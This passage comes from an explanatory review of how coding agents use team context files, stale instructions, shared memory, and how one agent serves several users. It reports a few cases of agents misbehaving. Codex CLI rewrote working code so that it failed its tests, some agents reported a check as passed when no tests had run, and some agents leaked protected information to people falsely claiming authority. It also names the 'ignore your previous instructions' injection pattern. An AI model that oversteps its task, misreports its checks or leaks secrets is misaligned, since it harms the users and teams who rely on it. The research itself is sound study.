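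Khatri then examined runs that had narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one case, the agent had the rule it was supposed to enforce but connected the check wrongly. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

Two other experiments had more favourable results. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small changes to ten projects, with and without the project's context file. With the file, Codex's median time per task fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and it wrote less text. They checked 50 results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not test whether the code was correct.

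Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested Claude Code with seven sets of rules on 58 SWE-bench tasks that it had solved in one or two of three trial runs. It passed 50% of the tasks without rules and between 57% and 64% with them. Rules taken at random from other projects did as well as rules chosen by experts, and rules for the wrong kind of programming did about as well as rules for the right kind. The researchers suspect that any set of rules makes the agent work more carefully. If so, the rules improved its work without giving it useful information about the project.

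### Why do the results differ?

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Lulla and colleagues measured speed, while Gloaguen and colleagues mainly measured whether the code worked. A file can make an agent faster or slower depending on its contents. In Khatri's experiment, one project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7 and finished in about 23% less time, although this comparison covered only five tasks. Instructions to run more tests would have the opposite effect.

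This may not fully explain why Codex became faster in one study and took more steps in the other, since both used versions of GPT-5.2. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines and selected projects whose files described the code's structure and conventions. Measuring time, cost and correctness for the same files on the same tasks would help settle the question.

The choice of tasks explains much of the apparent gain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose tasks where a small influence could turn a failure into a pass, and their best result amounts to eight more solved tasks out of 58. If the rules made no difference to the other 442 tasks in that version of SWE-bench, the overall success rate would rise by 1.6 percentage points, which is compatible with what Gloaguen and colleagues found.

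Some of the gain may also be due to chance. No single set of rules did significantly better than no rules, and all seven sets were compared with the same baseline, so an unlucky run without rules would make all of them look good. In another experiment on the same 58 tasks, the agent passed 60.3% without any rules, more than it had passed with several of the sets that had seemed to help.

Khatri offers another explanation. On six of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, one agent had mixed results while the other always passed or always failed. A context file could therefore appear to help only one agent because the tasks were at the right level of difficulty for that agent. This is a good reason to choose test tasks separately for each agent. It is a weaker explanation of the difference between Lulla and colleagues' results and those of Gloaguen and colleagues, because Khatri mistakenly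 says that Gloaguen and colleagues tested only Claude, when three of their four agents used other models.

### What do these tests leave out?

These experiments gave a file less opportunity to supply missing context. Gloaguen and colleagues found many of the original problem reports too vague to test, so they had an agent rewrite them with the expected behaviour and a precise specification. Lulla and colleagues also gave Codex detailed descriptions that a model had written from the finished changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues wanted rules that could apply to any project, so they left out project-specific rules, which made up about two-thirds of those they had collected.

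A program can also pass its tests without doing what the team wants. A conversion program could pass every test and still convert the closed accounts if no test covered them. It could also be correct but run in the wrong week. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that time and text length don't show whether a change fits the developers' intentions, and they plan to study this later.

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a case in which the agent needed to know a team decision to succeed. A small software project contained two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. An agent recorded the decision in one session, and another agent had to choose a module in a new session.

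Without the record, the agents called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed, and both a strong model and a weaker one chose the wrong module in all five of their runs. With the record, both chose the right module every time. A better model can't deduce a fact that people know but haven't written down. Muku designed the task so that the right choice depended on the record, so the result can't show how often such decisions matter in ordinary work.

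These results suggest that a context file adds little when the task description and the code already contain what the agent needs, but can be decisive when they don't. The instruction about closed accounts would matter more to the data team than a description of where each program is. There is little evidence about real teams, because none of these tests measured whether people and agents kept to decisions the team had made together.

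### Three teams that kept shared records

Between February and October 2026, Lindley and colleagues followed two teams and their own group to see what happens when people try to give agents a team's context. All three kept written records, but none found that giving agents access to them was enough.

The scientific team, whose members were rarely in the same place, kept slides, notes, data definitions and specifications in a repository called Common Context. Members answered an agent's questions together in a routine called a question loop. The agent asked one question at a time, and the answers helped to produce a written specification. The team made a plan, answered several rounds of questions and agreed on a final plan before letting the agent proceed.

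The question that drew three different answers came up in one of these loops. The members learned that they disagreed before the agent could act on any one person's view. The data team might discover a similar disagreement if an agent asked which customers count as active. The engineer might say those with an open account, the support specialist those who have been in touch this year, and the team lead those who have paid an invoice. An instruction in a context file to convert "active customers" would have looked clear to all three.

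The repository kept much of the team's material but little of its debate. When one member passed agent-written code to another, the code showed what the agent had done, but often not why the team had wanted it done that way. People did not always check the repository for updates, and agents did not reliably bring up relevant earlier work.

The machine-learning team relied on meetings. Its members set goals each quarter, planned their work two weeks at a time and kept the slides from their reviews. The slides recorded the team's decisions, but rarely its reasons or the alternatives it had rejected. Members who missed a meeting usually caught up by talking to a colleague, which left no record. Between meetings, people could believe they shared a goal while having slightly different ideas of what would count as success, and they often discovered this only at the next meeting. Agents had no shared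 statement of the team's intentions to check their work against.

Lindley and colleagues kept a transcript of every meeting in their shared repository, but it still had gaps. It did not include what people worked out in conversation with an agent, and the group struggled to agree on how to write its goals.

Current models can find a fact in a very long text, so the amount of text alone probably doesn't explain such problems. In another of Muku's tests, two models both found the current version of a data format halfway through a text of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), even though the text also contained similar but wrong versions. But that task had a clear question with one right answer, while an agent preparing a presentation from 186 transcripts first has to work out which remarks still express what the group wants.

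### Build, act, drift and rebuild

Lindley and colleagues use the term *coordination continuity* for how well collaborators keep a workable basis for relying on one another's actions as the work changes. They describe the process as a cycle with four stages, which need not follow one another neatly:

- **Build:** people and agents establish enough agreement to begin.
- **Act:** they work on that basis, and their work changes the situation.
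- **Drift:** their interpretations of the work move apart.
- **Rebuild:** they renew the agreement well enough to take the next step.

In the database example, the engineer explains the task to the agent on Monday, which gives them a shared understanding of the work, and the agent acts on it overnight. On Tuesday's call, the five people renew their agreement with one another but not with the agent, so the call widens the gap between their understanding of the work and the agent's.

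Drift doesn't always need repair. The engineer may think the new format will save a lot of time while the support specialist doubts it, but they can still work together as long as they agree on when to move the records. Lindley and colleagues want people and agents to rebuild their agreement at "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a record that may no longer hold and a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect others. For the data team, these moments would include the start of the real conversion and the final switch.

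The cases illustrate this account but do not test it. The two team studies focused on only four and seven people, and the researchers in the third case were judging a system they had built. They also used AI tools in their analysis, although they checked the results against the original material. Nobody has yet measured whether teams that rebuild their agreement at consequential moments make fewer mistakes.

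### Why does context stay missing?

Missing context is information that the team has but the agent was never given or cannot find. It persists partly because people do not write down what seems obvious. Everyone on the data team knows that invoices go out on Fridays, so mentioning it in every plan would waste their time. Clark and Brennan's theory predicts that people will save effort by leaving out whatever is already in their common ground. This works among the five people but fails with an agent that does not share that ground. Oyamada and colleagues list similar facts that offices seldom record, such as who approves what and what the internal jargon means.

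The person who has the information may also not know that anyone needs it. The support specialist knew about the invoicing program but not about Monday's job, and the engineer knew about the job but had not thought of the invoices.

Reasons are especially easy to lose because they come up in discussion, and the people who took part already know them. Recording every discussion would give everyone more to search. Lindley and colleagues instead recommend keeping the reasons a later reader needs to judge a decision. For Tuesday's decision, one sentence about the invoicing program would be enough, without the ten minutes of conversation that led to it.

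A complete record still needs interpretation. Suppose the transcript of Tuesday's call includes "we should probably hold off on the move". A member who was there knows whether this was one person's opinion or the team's decision, whether it covered tests on the copy, and whether the engineer agreed, but a reader cannot tell from the words alone. In Lindley and colleagues' terms, a reader has to judge a record's status as well as its contents, including whether it is current and how far the team accepts it. An explanation added to the record may help, but it also has to be interpreted.

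Question loops can bring out some of what people leave unsaid, but only if the agent asks the right questions. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested did not ask about restrictions they had no reason to suspect. Before any step that is hard to undo, the data team could have the agent ask a few fixed questions, such as "Which other programs read these records?" and "Has the team changed its plans since you gave me this task?" The agent doesn't need to know anything about invoices to ask these. The first question should go to the support specialist as well as the engineer, because on Monday the engineer would probably have answered that no other program would be affected.

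## What do agents do when the written context is out of date?

Stale context is recorded information that was once correct and no longer is. For example, the data team's context file warns that the current invoicing program can read only the old format. The warning will become misleading in the week of 16 March, when the new program arrives. An agent that reads it in April may refuse to convert the remaining records, or change converted ones back. Stale context is harder to notice than missing context because the agent seems to have its answer already.

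### How common is stale context?

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 612 context files from 356 randomly chosen GitHub repositories. The checker searches for the function, file and script names from each context file in both the current code and the code from the day someone added the file. A name that appears only in the older version counts as stale. The checker found at least one stale name in 23.0% of the repositories.

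Usually there was only one stale name, and the 230 found in total made up 1.3% of the names the checker could verify. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the 230 and found that 32 were really stale. The rest were unclear cases or false alarms, such as ordinary English words. The checker also missed names that people had added to the files later. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

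Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, looked up the files and folders that context files mention in 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that about 2.2% of these references were wrong, and that slightly more than half of the errors had been there from the start. By the time of the study, developers or their agents had fixed 61% of the references that became stale later, most often in the same change that moved the code. The others had been stale for a median of 59 days, so people seem to fix a stale reference immediately or leave it for a long time.

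These studies cover only references that a program can look up. No such program could check whether the data team's decision to postpone the move is still in effect.

### When the file and the code disagree

Suppose a team's context file tells agents to show progress messages with the `print` command, but the team has since changed all its code to use a logging system. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do in this situation. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one set of conventions and the code consistently followed another. In each project, they requested a new feature that required the agent to choose between the file's convention and the code's four or five times. The projects covered 16 kinds of conflict, including how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. For each kind, the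 conventions were swapped between file and code in some projects, so an agent's general preference for one convention could not explain the results.

Xu and Wu ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file told the agent to follow the conventions in the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply.

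| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

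Claude Code usually noticed the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the modules were wrong. Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the code from 17 of those 20 runs failed them. In one project, Codex CLI had replaced a data structure that the tests still relied on.

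### Do agents follow the file because it arrives as an instruction?

Xu and Wu's explanation concerns how text reaches the model. Each message in the context window has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the roles in Codex, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Codex puts the contents of AGENTS.md in a user message, before the person's own request. The model sees the existing code only after the agent opens a file, and receives it as tool output.

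Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, to keep a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" from taking control of any agent that opens it. But the same ranking may lead an agent to follow a stale line in a context file. For example, "Use `print` for progress messages" is worded as an instruction, though it records how the code once looked. After the code changes, the line still ranks above the code that contradicts it, because the agent reads that code as tool output.

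If this is right, agents should follow a stale file even after noticing that it conflicts with the code, and they should follow the code if told that it takes precedence. Both predictions held, but other explanations also fit these results. An agent might prefer the file because a rule is more explicit than an example, or because it assumes that the team wants people to follow its written rules. In either case, the agent would also obey an instruction to put the code first.

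A more direct test, which Xu and Wu did not try, would keep the wording the same and change only how it reaches the model, for instance by pasting the existing code into the user's message. An earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put the written rules in an ordinary project file called STYLE.md, which probably reached the model as tool output, just as the code did. In 39 trials, agents followed the rules wherever the two conflicted, even when the rules required worse code. Agents may have given the file more weight because they were instructed to consult it, but the paper does not determine the cause.

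The added sentence contained both an order of precedence and a request to list inconsistencies. For Codex CLI, the request may have mattered as much as the order of precedence, because it gave the agent a reason to look for conflicts. Testing the two separately would show how much each contributes.

The experiment also doesn't show that following the file was unreasonable. A team that had just adopted `print` and not yet converted its older modules could have the same file and code. A human colleague would probably ask whether the file or the code was current, but these agents worked unattended and had nobody to ask.

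### When the agent succeeds anyway

A stale convention can leave visible traces in the finished code, while a stale command or folder name may leave none. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real lines from three projects that had become outdated when developers moved files: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and the steps for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked in Claude Code on 22 small bugs that the researchers had planted in those projects. The researchers tested each bug with the line stale, corrected and absent, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

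The table shows how many runs used the old folder or file.

| Outdated line | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Agents used an outdated line in the written context when their task involved what the line described. Every bug in the first project required running the tests, but none in the second required the file whose listed location was out of date.

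Agents fixed the bug in 242 of the 244 runs with a stale line and 240 of the 244 with a corrected one, so success rates alone would suggest that the stale lines did no harm. The test command shows what they hide. In July 2026, the developers of pyflow, a program for analysing code, moved some tests from the folder `tests/ifds` to `tests/analysis/ifds`. The context file still told agents to run `pytest tests/ifds`. In one run, Sonnet found and fixed the bug in three steps, then checked the fix:

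1. Sonnet ran the command from the file, but passed its output through `tail`, a small program that shows only the last few lines.
2. The testing program, pytest, could not find the folder. It ran no tests and ended with an error.
3. The command line reported only whether the last program in the chain had worked. That was `tail`, which had worked perfectly.
4. Claude Code therefore recorded the whole command as a success, although the text on the screen stated that no tests had run.

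With the stale command, Sonnet needed two more attempts to check its fix, whereas one was enough with the corrected command. In 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, its first check after the fix tested nothing, and an agent that stopped there could have reported in good faith that the fix was tested. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and they could not detect extra work for Haiku or in the other two projects.

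Agents that used an old path nearly always recovered, usually by searching the repository. But only 21 of those 133 runs ended with a report that mentioned the outdated line, and none suggested correcting it. No agent edited a context file in any of the 732 runs. Because the task was only to fix a bug, many users would not want an agent to change other files without asking. But the next agent will try the same old path, and the maintainers may never learn that the line is outdated.

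These agents recovered because the old folder no longer existed. An outdated convention doesn't produce an error like that, since `print` still works. An outdated decision doesn't either. If the data team brings the move forward and nobody changes the file, an agent will wait until the week of 16 March with no sign that it should have started.

### Correct the line or delete it?

Mohammadi and colleagues compared the effects of a correct standard, no standard and a wrong one. Agents wrote a series of small programs, each involving ten choices between a better and a worse practice. One choice was whether to store money in whole cents or as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

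| What the agent had | Choices that followed the better practice |
|---|---|
| A correct written standard | 100% |
| No standard, only code that showed the better practice | 33% |
| A wrong standard, and code that showed the better practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated conventions file is better than leaving it in place, but their figures support correcting it even more strongly. The outdated file in their experiment was wrong on all ten points, so the results do not show that a team should delete a file with only one wrong line out of ten.

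In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, agents still had some problems when the stale line was deleted. Without the instruction for adding a component, they guessed the old folder in a quarter of their runs. Without the test command, Sonnet had to work out how to test its fix, and made as many tool calls as with the stale command.

A correction should replace the outdated line. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory rules. Putting the correction in another file may not help. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Codex joins the AGENTS.md files that apply to a folder, putting the most specific one last, so a later line has priority only because of its position.

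### Finding stale lines before an agent uses them

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer game with Claude Code. The agents worked from 54 context documents totaling about 26,000 lines. Outdated documents were the main cause of failure. In one case, a description of the combat system still listed character statistics that the game had replaced. An agent used the old statistics to calculate damage, and its code looked correct until testing revealed the error.

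Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week. Vasilopoulos also wrote a drift detector that runs when a session starts. It checks recent changes to the project against a list of which source files belong to which document. If the source files have changed but the document has not, it adds a warning to the agent's context window. The detector does not determine whether the document is wrong, and it would miss a team decision that had not yet changed any code. This is one developer's account of one project, with no measurement of how much the detector helped.

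GitHub (2026) requires its Copilot agents to check each stored memory against the lines of code it cites before using it. To test this, GitHub added false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents found the contradictions and corrected the memories in every case. Together with Xu and Wu's result, this suggests that agents can check a written claim against the code when told to. But a memory that cites the right lines and describes them incorrectly would be harder to catch.

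Other systems remove the old information before the agent sees it. *EA-Graph* (2026) ties each stored claim to the code that supported it and withdraws the claim when that code changes. *PROJECTMEM* (2026) cites a test of MemStrata, which retires an old value as soon as it stores a new one for the same item. When forced to answer questions about 130 changes from real software fixes, a system that only searched for relevant notes gave the outdated value 36% to 38% of the time, while MemStrata almost never did.

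Expiry dates require less work but are less precise. GitHub deletes a Copilot memory that no agent has used for 28 days. In Ghimire and Damian's data, half of the references that became stale did so within 20 days, which means many errors would appear before a 28-day deadline. The rule could also delete something rarely needed but important, such as the instruction to leave closed accounts alone. An expiry date suits a temporary decision better, because the person who records the decision often knows when it will end.

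Even with checks and dates, someone must decide what each line should say. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes how an OpenAI team's single large AGENTS.md turned into "a graveyard of stale rules". One problem was that the team could not easily check who owned each part and whether it was current. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to separate documents. Automatic checks now cover those documents, and an agent regularly looks for outdated passages and proposes corrections. No experiment has tested whether naming an owner for each line makes it more accurate, but an agent would at least have someone to ask.

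### When the file is right and the code is wrong

Xu and Wu recommend their sentence to all users of coding agents, and suggest that developers build the same rule into the agents. But the file was the outdated source in all 40 of their projects, so following the code was always right. They did not measure how much harm the sentence would do where the file is correct.

Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written, and the code that broke them was usually older than the project's first context file. Many of these rules seem to describe the code a team wants. One told agents not to use a library called MUI because the team was removing it, but 132 places in the code still imported it. An agent that followed the existing code over the rule might keep adding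 uses of MUI while the team removed the old ones.

Lopopolo found that Codex copies the patterns already in a project, including poor ones. The team spent every Friday cleaning up the results, until it wrote down its principles and had agents look for code that broke them. A general rule that agents should trust the code when it conflicts with the written context would undermine those principles.

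The mistake could be serious for the data team. Suppose an older conversion program converts every account because it predates the auditors' request for closed accounts in their original format. An agent that followed Xu and Wu's sentence might copy that program and convert the closed accounts too.

The team could avoid a general rule by marking what kind of statement each line is, who looks after it and when to check it:

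```
- RULE (team lead): do not convert closed accounts, even if older
  programs do. The auditors need them in their original format.
- FACT (support specialist, check by 16 March): the invoicing
  program can read only the old format.
- GOAL (engineer): write new programs for the new format. Many
  existing programs still use the old one.
```

An agent should follow a written rule even if the existing code breaks it, check a written fact before relying on it, and apply a written goal only to new work. Ghimire and Damian similarly advise developers to mark goals as such, and to have software reject code that breaks an important rule. Nobody has tested whether agents handle lines in the written context better when they are marked.

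### Outside software

Evidence from other kinds of work is scarce. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when new information makes an older memory invalid, using 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. The best model tested in spring 2026 scored 55.2%. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation still held, and failed to see that one change in a person's life affected other things the models remembered. Some retrieved the new information but did not act on it.

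*PACMI* (2026) points out that searching for relevant memories does not stop an agent from using outdated ones, since an outdated memory can be just as relevant to a question as the current one. Suppose a recruiter's agent stores the salary range for a job, and the company later raises it. A search for the job's salary could return both the old and new ranges. If the agent uses the old range in an offer, no test will catch the mistake, and the candidate may be the first person to notice it.

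Both works are about an agent's long-term memory, not files that a whole team maintains. They also give a reason to keep outdated information somewhere. *PACMI* preserves old memories as history, which the data team would need to explain later why it had converted 42,000 records and then changed them back.

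## What counts as common ground when one agent serves many people?

Everyone on the data team can read its context file, but an agent also learns a lot in conversations that include only some of them. So far, only the engineer has talked to the agent. Suppose the team now lets all five members use it. The agent will soon have common ground with the engineer that it doesn't have with the support specialist, and it has to allow for this whenever it writes to either of them or to both.

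People routinely choose words that suit what they share with particular listeners, which Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call audience design. Listeners take this into account. In an example from *Understanding perspective-taking in multiparty conversations*, A and B are New Yorkers who know Rockefeller Centre, and C has never heard of it. If A mentions a "building with flags of various nations" while C is there, B can infer that A means Rockefeller Centre and is describing it for C's benefit. If C is absent, B may think that A means some other building.

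### Who is part of the conversation?

Suppose the engineer asks the agent in the team's chat how many records are still in the new format. The engineer is the speaker and the agent is the addressee. The team lead, who belongs to the chat but isn't being asked, is what Clark calls a side participant. An overhearer has no rights or responsibilities in the conversation. Madureira and Schlangen (2024) explain in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* that Clark divides overhearers into bystanders, whose presence the speakers know about, and eavesdroppers, who listen secretly or at a later time.

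Side participants build up common ground with the speaker just as addressees do, because they share the responsibility for following what people say. Overhearers do not, according to the account of Clark's theory by Branigan, Bell and McLean (2016), in *Do You Know What I Know?*

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested this with 32 groups of three students. One student, the director, described 12 abstract figures so that a partner behind a screen could put them in the right order. They did this six times, and their descriptions became much shorter. In an example from the same researchers' earlier work, a pair needed 54 words to identify a figure in the first round and four in the sixth, when the director called it "stair climber". After six rounds with the first partner, the director repeated the task with the third student, who had spent those rounds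 in one of four places.

| Where the third student had been | First round together | Director's words per figure |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, silent, able to see and hear everything | 70 seconds | 15 |
| In another room, seeing and hearing everything by video | 128 seconds | 23 |
| In another room, doing something else | 196 seconds | 30 |
| In the same room, able to hear but not to see the figures | 217 seconds | 46 |

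Directors knew that the student beside them and the student watching by video had the same information, yet they explained more to the one who had watched by video. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that directors could see the student beside them paying attention, and could take that student's silence as a sign of understanding. The students in the video condition came from a different university, but the groups had worked equally fast in the first six rounds.

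An agent that silently receives every message in the team's chat is like the student watching by video, because nobody can see whether it has taken anything in. An agent that reads the transcript of Tuesday's call afterwards is an eavesdropper in Clark's sense, even though it has permission. Branigan and colleagues cite an experiment by Schober and Clark in which overhearers understood a director's descriptions less well than the addressee did. The overhearers heard the whole conversation and could pause and replay it, but they could not ask the director what a description meant.

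Madureira and Schlangen argue that language models also learn conversation as overhearers, from exchanges they took no part in. In a small pilot, they showed three people 90 moments from a drawing game and asked whether they would request clarification at each one. The original player had done so at half of them. The four people, counting the original player, agreed barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). A transcript therefore gives a model little basis for learning when a particular listener needed to ask.

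### Thirty-one audiences

When the agent writes a message, each of the five people is either in its audience or not. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, but one of them contains nobody, which leaves 31 possible audiences.

| People in the audience | Possible audiences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 |
| Total | 31 |

A team of *n* people has 2ⁿ − 1 possible audiences, so a team of ten has 1,023. The agent can record who took part in each conversation and use that to work out what any group has discussed together, so it doesn't need a separate record for each audience.

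A list of who knows each fact would not show whether those people know that the others know it too. If the agent tells the engineer about the 800 failed records on Wednesday and the team lead on Thursday, the list would show both names beside that fact, but the engineer might still spend time preparing to tell the lead. The agent can fix this by sending both of them one message that begins "As I told each of you separately".

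### Three ways to misjudge the audience

On Wednesday, the support specialist privately tells the agent that they plan to leave the company in April, and asks it to write instructions so that a successor can run the invoicing program. On Thursday, the agent treats this private remark as common ground for all five team members by posting in the team's chat that the instructions will be ready "before the specialist leaves".

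The agent can also mistakenly assume that everyone has seen what it told one person. Suppose the agent has discussed the 800 failed records with the engineer, and the specialist then asks whether Friday's invoices can go out. The agent answers, "Yes, apart from the old address fields." The engineer would understand this. The specialist might take it to mean that some invoices will have badly formatted addresses, when in fact 800 customers will get no invoice.

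The third mistake is to follow the latest instruction instead of a team decision. The team's analyst, who was on Tuesday's call, thought "the move" meant only the final switch. On Wednesday the analyst writes to the agent, "Please finish converting the records today, I need them for a report." The agent starts converting again. When an agent has only one user, a new instruction usually replaces an old one, but a team's decision should stand until someone with the authority to change it does so.

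### How well do models serve several users?

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace such mistakes to how developers train models. The training data normally has a single "user" role, so software that connects several people to a model has to put all their messages into that role, each preceded by a name. Training also tends to combine people's preferences into one score. The model therefore has no built-in way to represent that two people want different things or may see different information.

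They gave 26 models three kinds of task with simulated employees. In the first, the employees' instructions could conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about its progress. The model had to choose which instructions to follow, based on the company's interests and each person's rank, and then carry them out. In the second, the model had to guard restricted information, such as salaries, while some people tried to get it by falsely claiming authority. In the third, it had to find a meeting time by asking people when they were free. The table shows the four models with the best average scores, out of 100.

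| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Helping authorised people | Arranging a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost no protected information, but often failed to help people who had a right to it. Claude Sonnet 5 helped them more often but also leaked more. Its score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have made it look safer than it was. Colleagues seldom try to trick an agent, so a real team might see fewer leaks, but it may also use the same agent for far more than ten rounds.

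The models were good at choosing between conflicting instructions, but they received all the instructions at once. The test therefore doesn't show whether an agent would abandon an earlier decision because of a later message. Conflict also made the models worse at carrying out the instructions they chose to follow. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2% correctly when people's requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

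Yang, Zhu and colleagues warn against copying the test's ranking of employees in real use. They think authority should come from an explicit policy based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent. Rank alone would be a poor guide for the data team, because the support specialist may be junior to the engineer but is the one who knows about the invoices. Under the team's context file, anyone can already pause a job, but only the engineer and the team lead can start or cancel one. This is sensible because an unnecessary pause delays work by a few hours, while a wrong restart could stop Friday's invoices.

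### Leaks through shared memory

An agent can leak the specialist's plans without mentioning them in a reply. If it saves "specialist leaving in April" in a memory that all its sessions read, the analyst's next session will start with that information in the context window. *AgentLeak* (2026) tests for this in 1,000 scenarios, examining agents' messages to one another and their shared memory as well as their final answers. Checking only the final answers missed most of the privacy violations.

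*Harness-MU* (2026) uses a fixed check outside the model to block any response that would reveal protected information to the wrong person, rather than relying on the model to withhold it. The check works only if somebody has marked the information as protected. Even then, an agent can reveal a secret through its actions. For example, if it suddenly plans all of April's invoicing work around the engineer, the team may guess why.

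A memory that records the audience of each entry would give both the model and an outside check something to work with:

```
- Move postponed to the week of 16 March.
  Audience: all five (Tuesday's call). Can change it: engineer, team lead.
- 800 records are still in the new format.
  Audience: engineer (Wednesday). Tell the specialist before Friday.
- Specialist plans to leave in April.
  Audience: specialist only. Do not mention or use with anyone else.
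```

The agent hasn't told the others about the second entry yet, but the entry isn't private. So a rule that hid everything outside a person's own conversations would hide news the specialist needs.

### Three designs for a shared agent

A team can talk to its agent in one shared thread, give each member a private thread with the same agent, or give each member a separate agent. The table describes a typical version of each design.

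| | One shared thread | Private threads, shared memory | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see what? | Everyone sees every message | Each person sees their own thread and the shared memory; the agent sees everything | Each person sees their own agent's work; agents see what other agents send them |
| Who may change the memory? | Anyone, by posting a message that the others can see | The agent, which decides what to copy from private threads, unless the team requires approval | Each person, for their own agent only |
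| Who settles conflicting instructions? | The people, who can see the conflict | The agent has to notice the conflict and raise it | The agents negotiate, or the one that acts first prevails |
| Main risk | People stop reading a busy thread | Private remarks reach the shared memory | Agents work from different versions of the plan |

In a shared thread, the specialist would probably have seen the analyst's request and objected. With private threads, only the agent would know that the two people wanted different things. But the specialist would be very unlikely to mention leaving the company in a shared thread, and every message there distracts people who may not need to read it. A team could use the shared thread for decisions and private threads for questions, as long as the agent posts to the shared thread any request that conflicts with a decision.

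### Do people change a shared agent?

People may not change an agent even when the software allows everyone to do so. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 14 teams, most of them pairs, a shared text editor for a week. The 30 participants could create an agent by writing a profile of its role and skills. Any team member could edit any profile or use any agent, and the agents replied in comments visible to the whole team.

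The teams created 39 agents. In the 13 teams with complete logs, people updated agent profiles 11 times, and the agent's creator made ten of those updates. Members of all but two teams described agents as belonging to their creators. One member said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." Some members did not want to come back to an agent and find it behaving differently.

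They were much more willing to use one another's agents and the agents' output. Of the 136 accepted suggestions that agents had made in reply to comments, 48 were accepted by someone other than the person who had asked. On average, people took about an hour to accept a suggestion a teammate had requested, compared with two minutes for one they had requested themselves. An agent's reply to one person thus gave that person's teammates a suggestion to review as well.

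The study used real teams, so it is more relevant to the data team than any test with simulated users. But the teams were tiny, a profile contains no team decisions, and the agents could only comment on a text. Still, the results suggest that opening a memory to everyone won't ensure that everyone keeps it up to date. For example, the specialist may not update the engineer's line about the invoicing program, even after the new program arrives.

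### One agent for everyone or one each?

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several simulated users needed the same limited resource:

- Researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs.
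- Patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Programmers wanted their changes merged before a release deadline.
- Friends or colleagues placed a group order or made a joint booking, and one of them had a special request.

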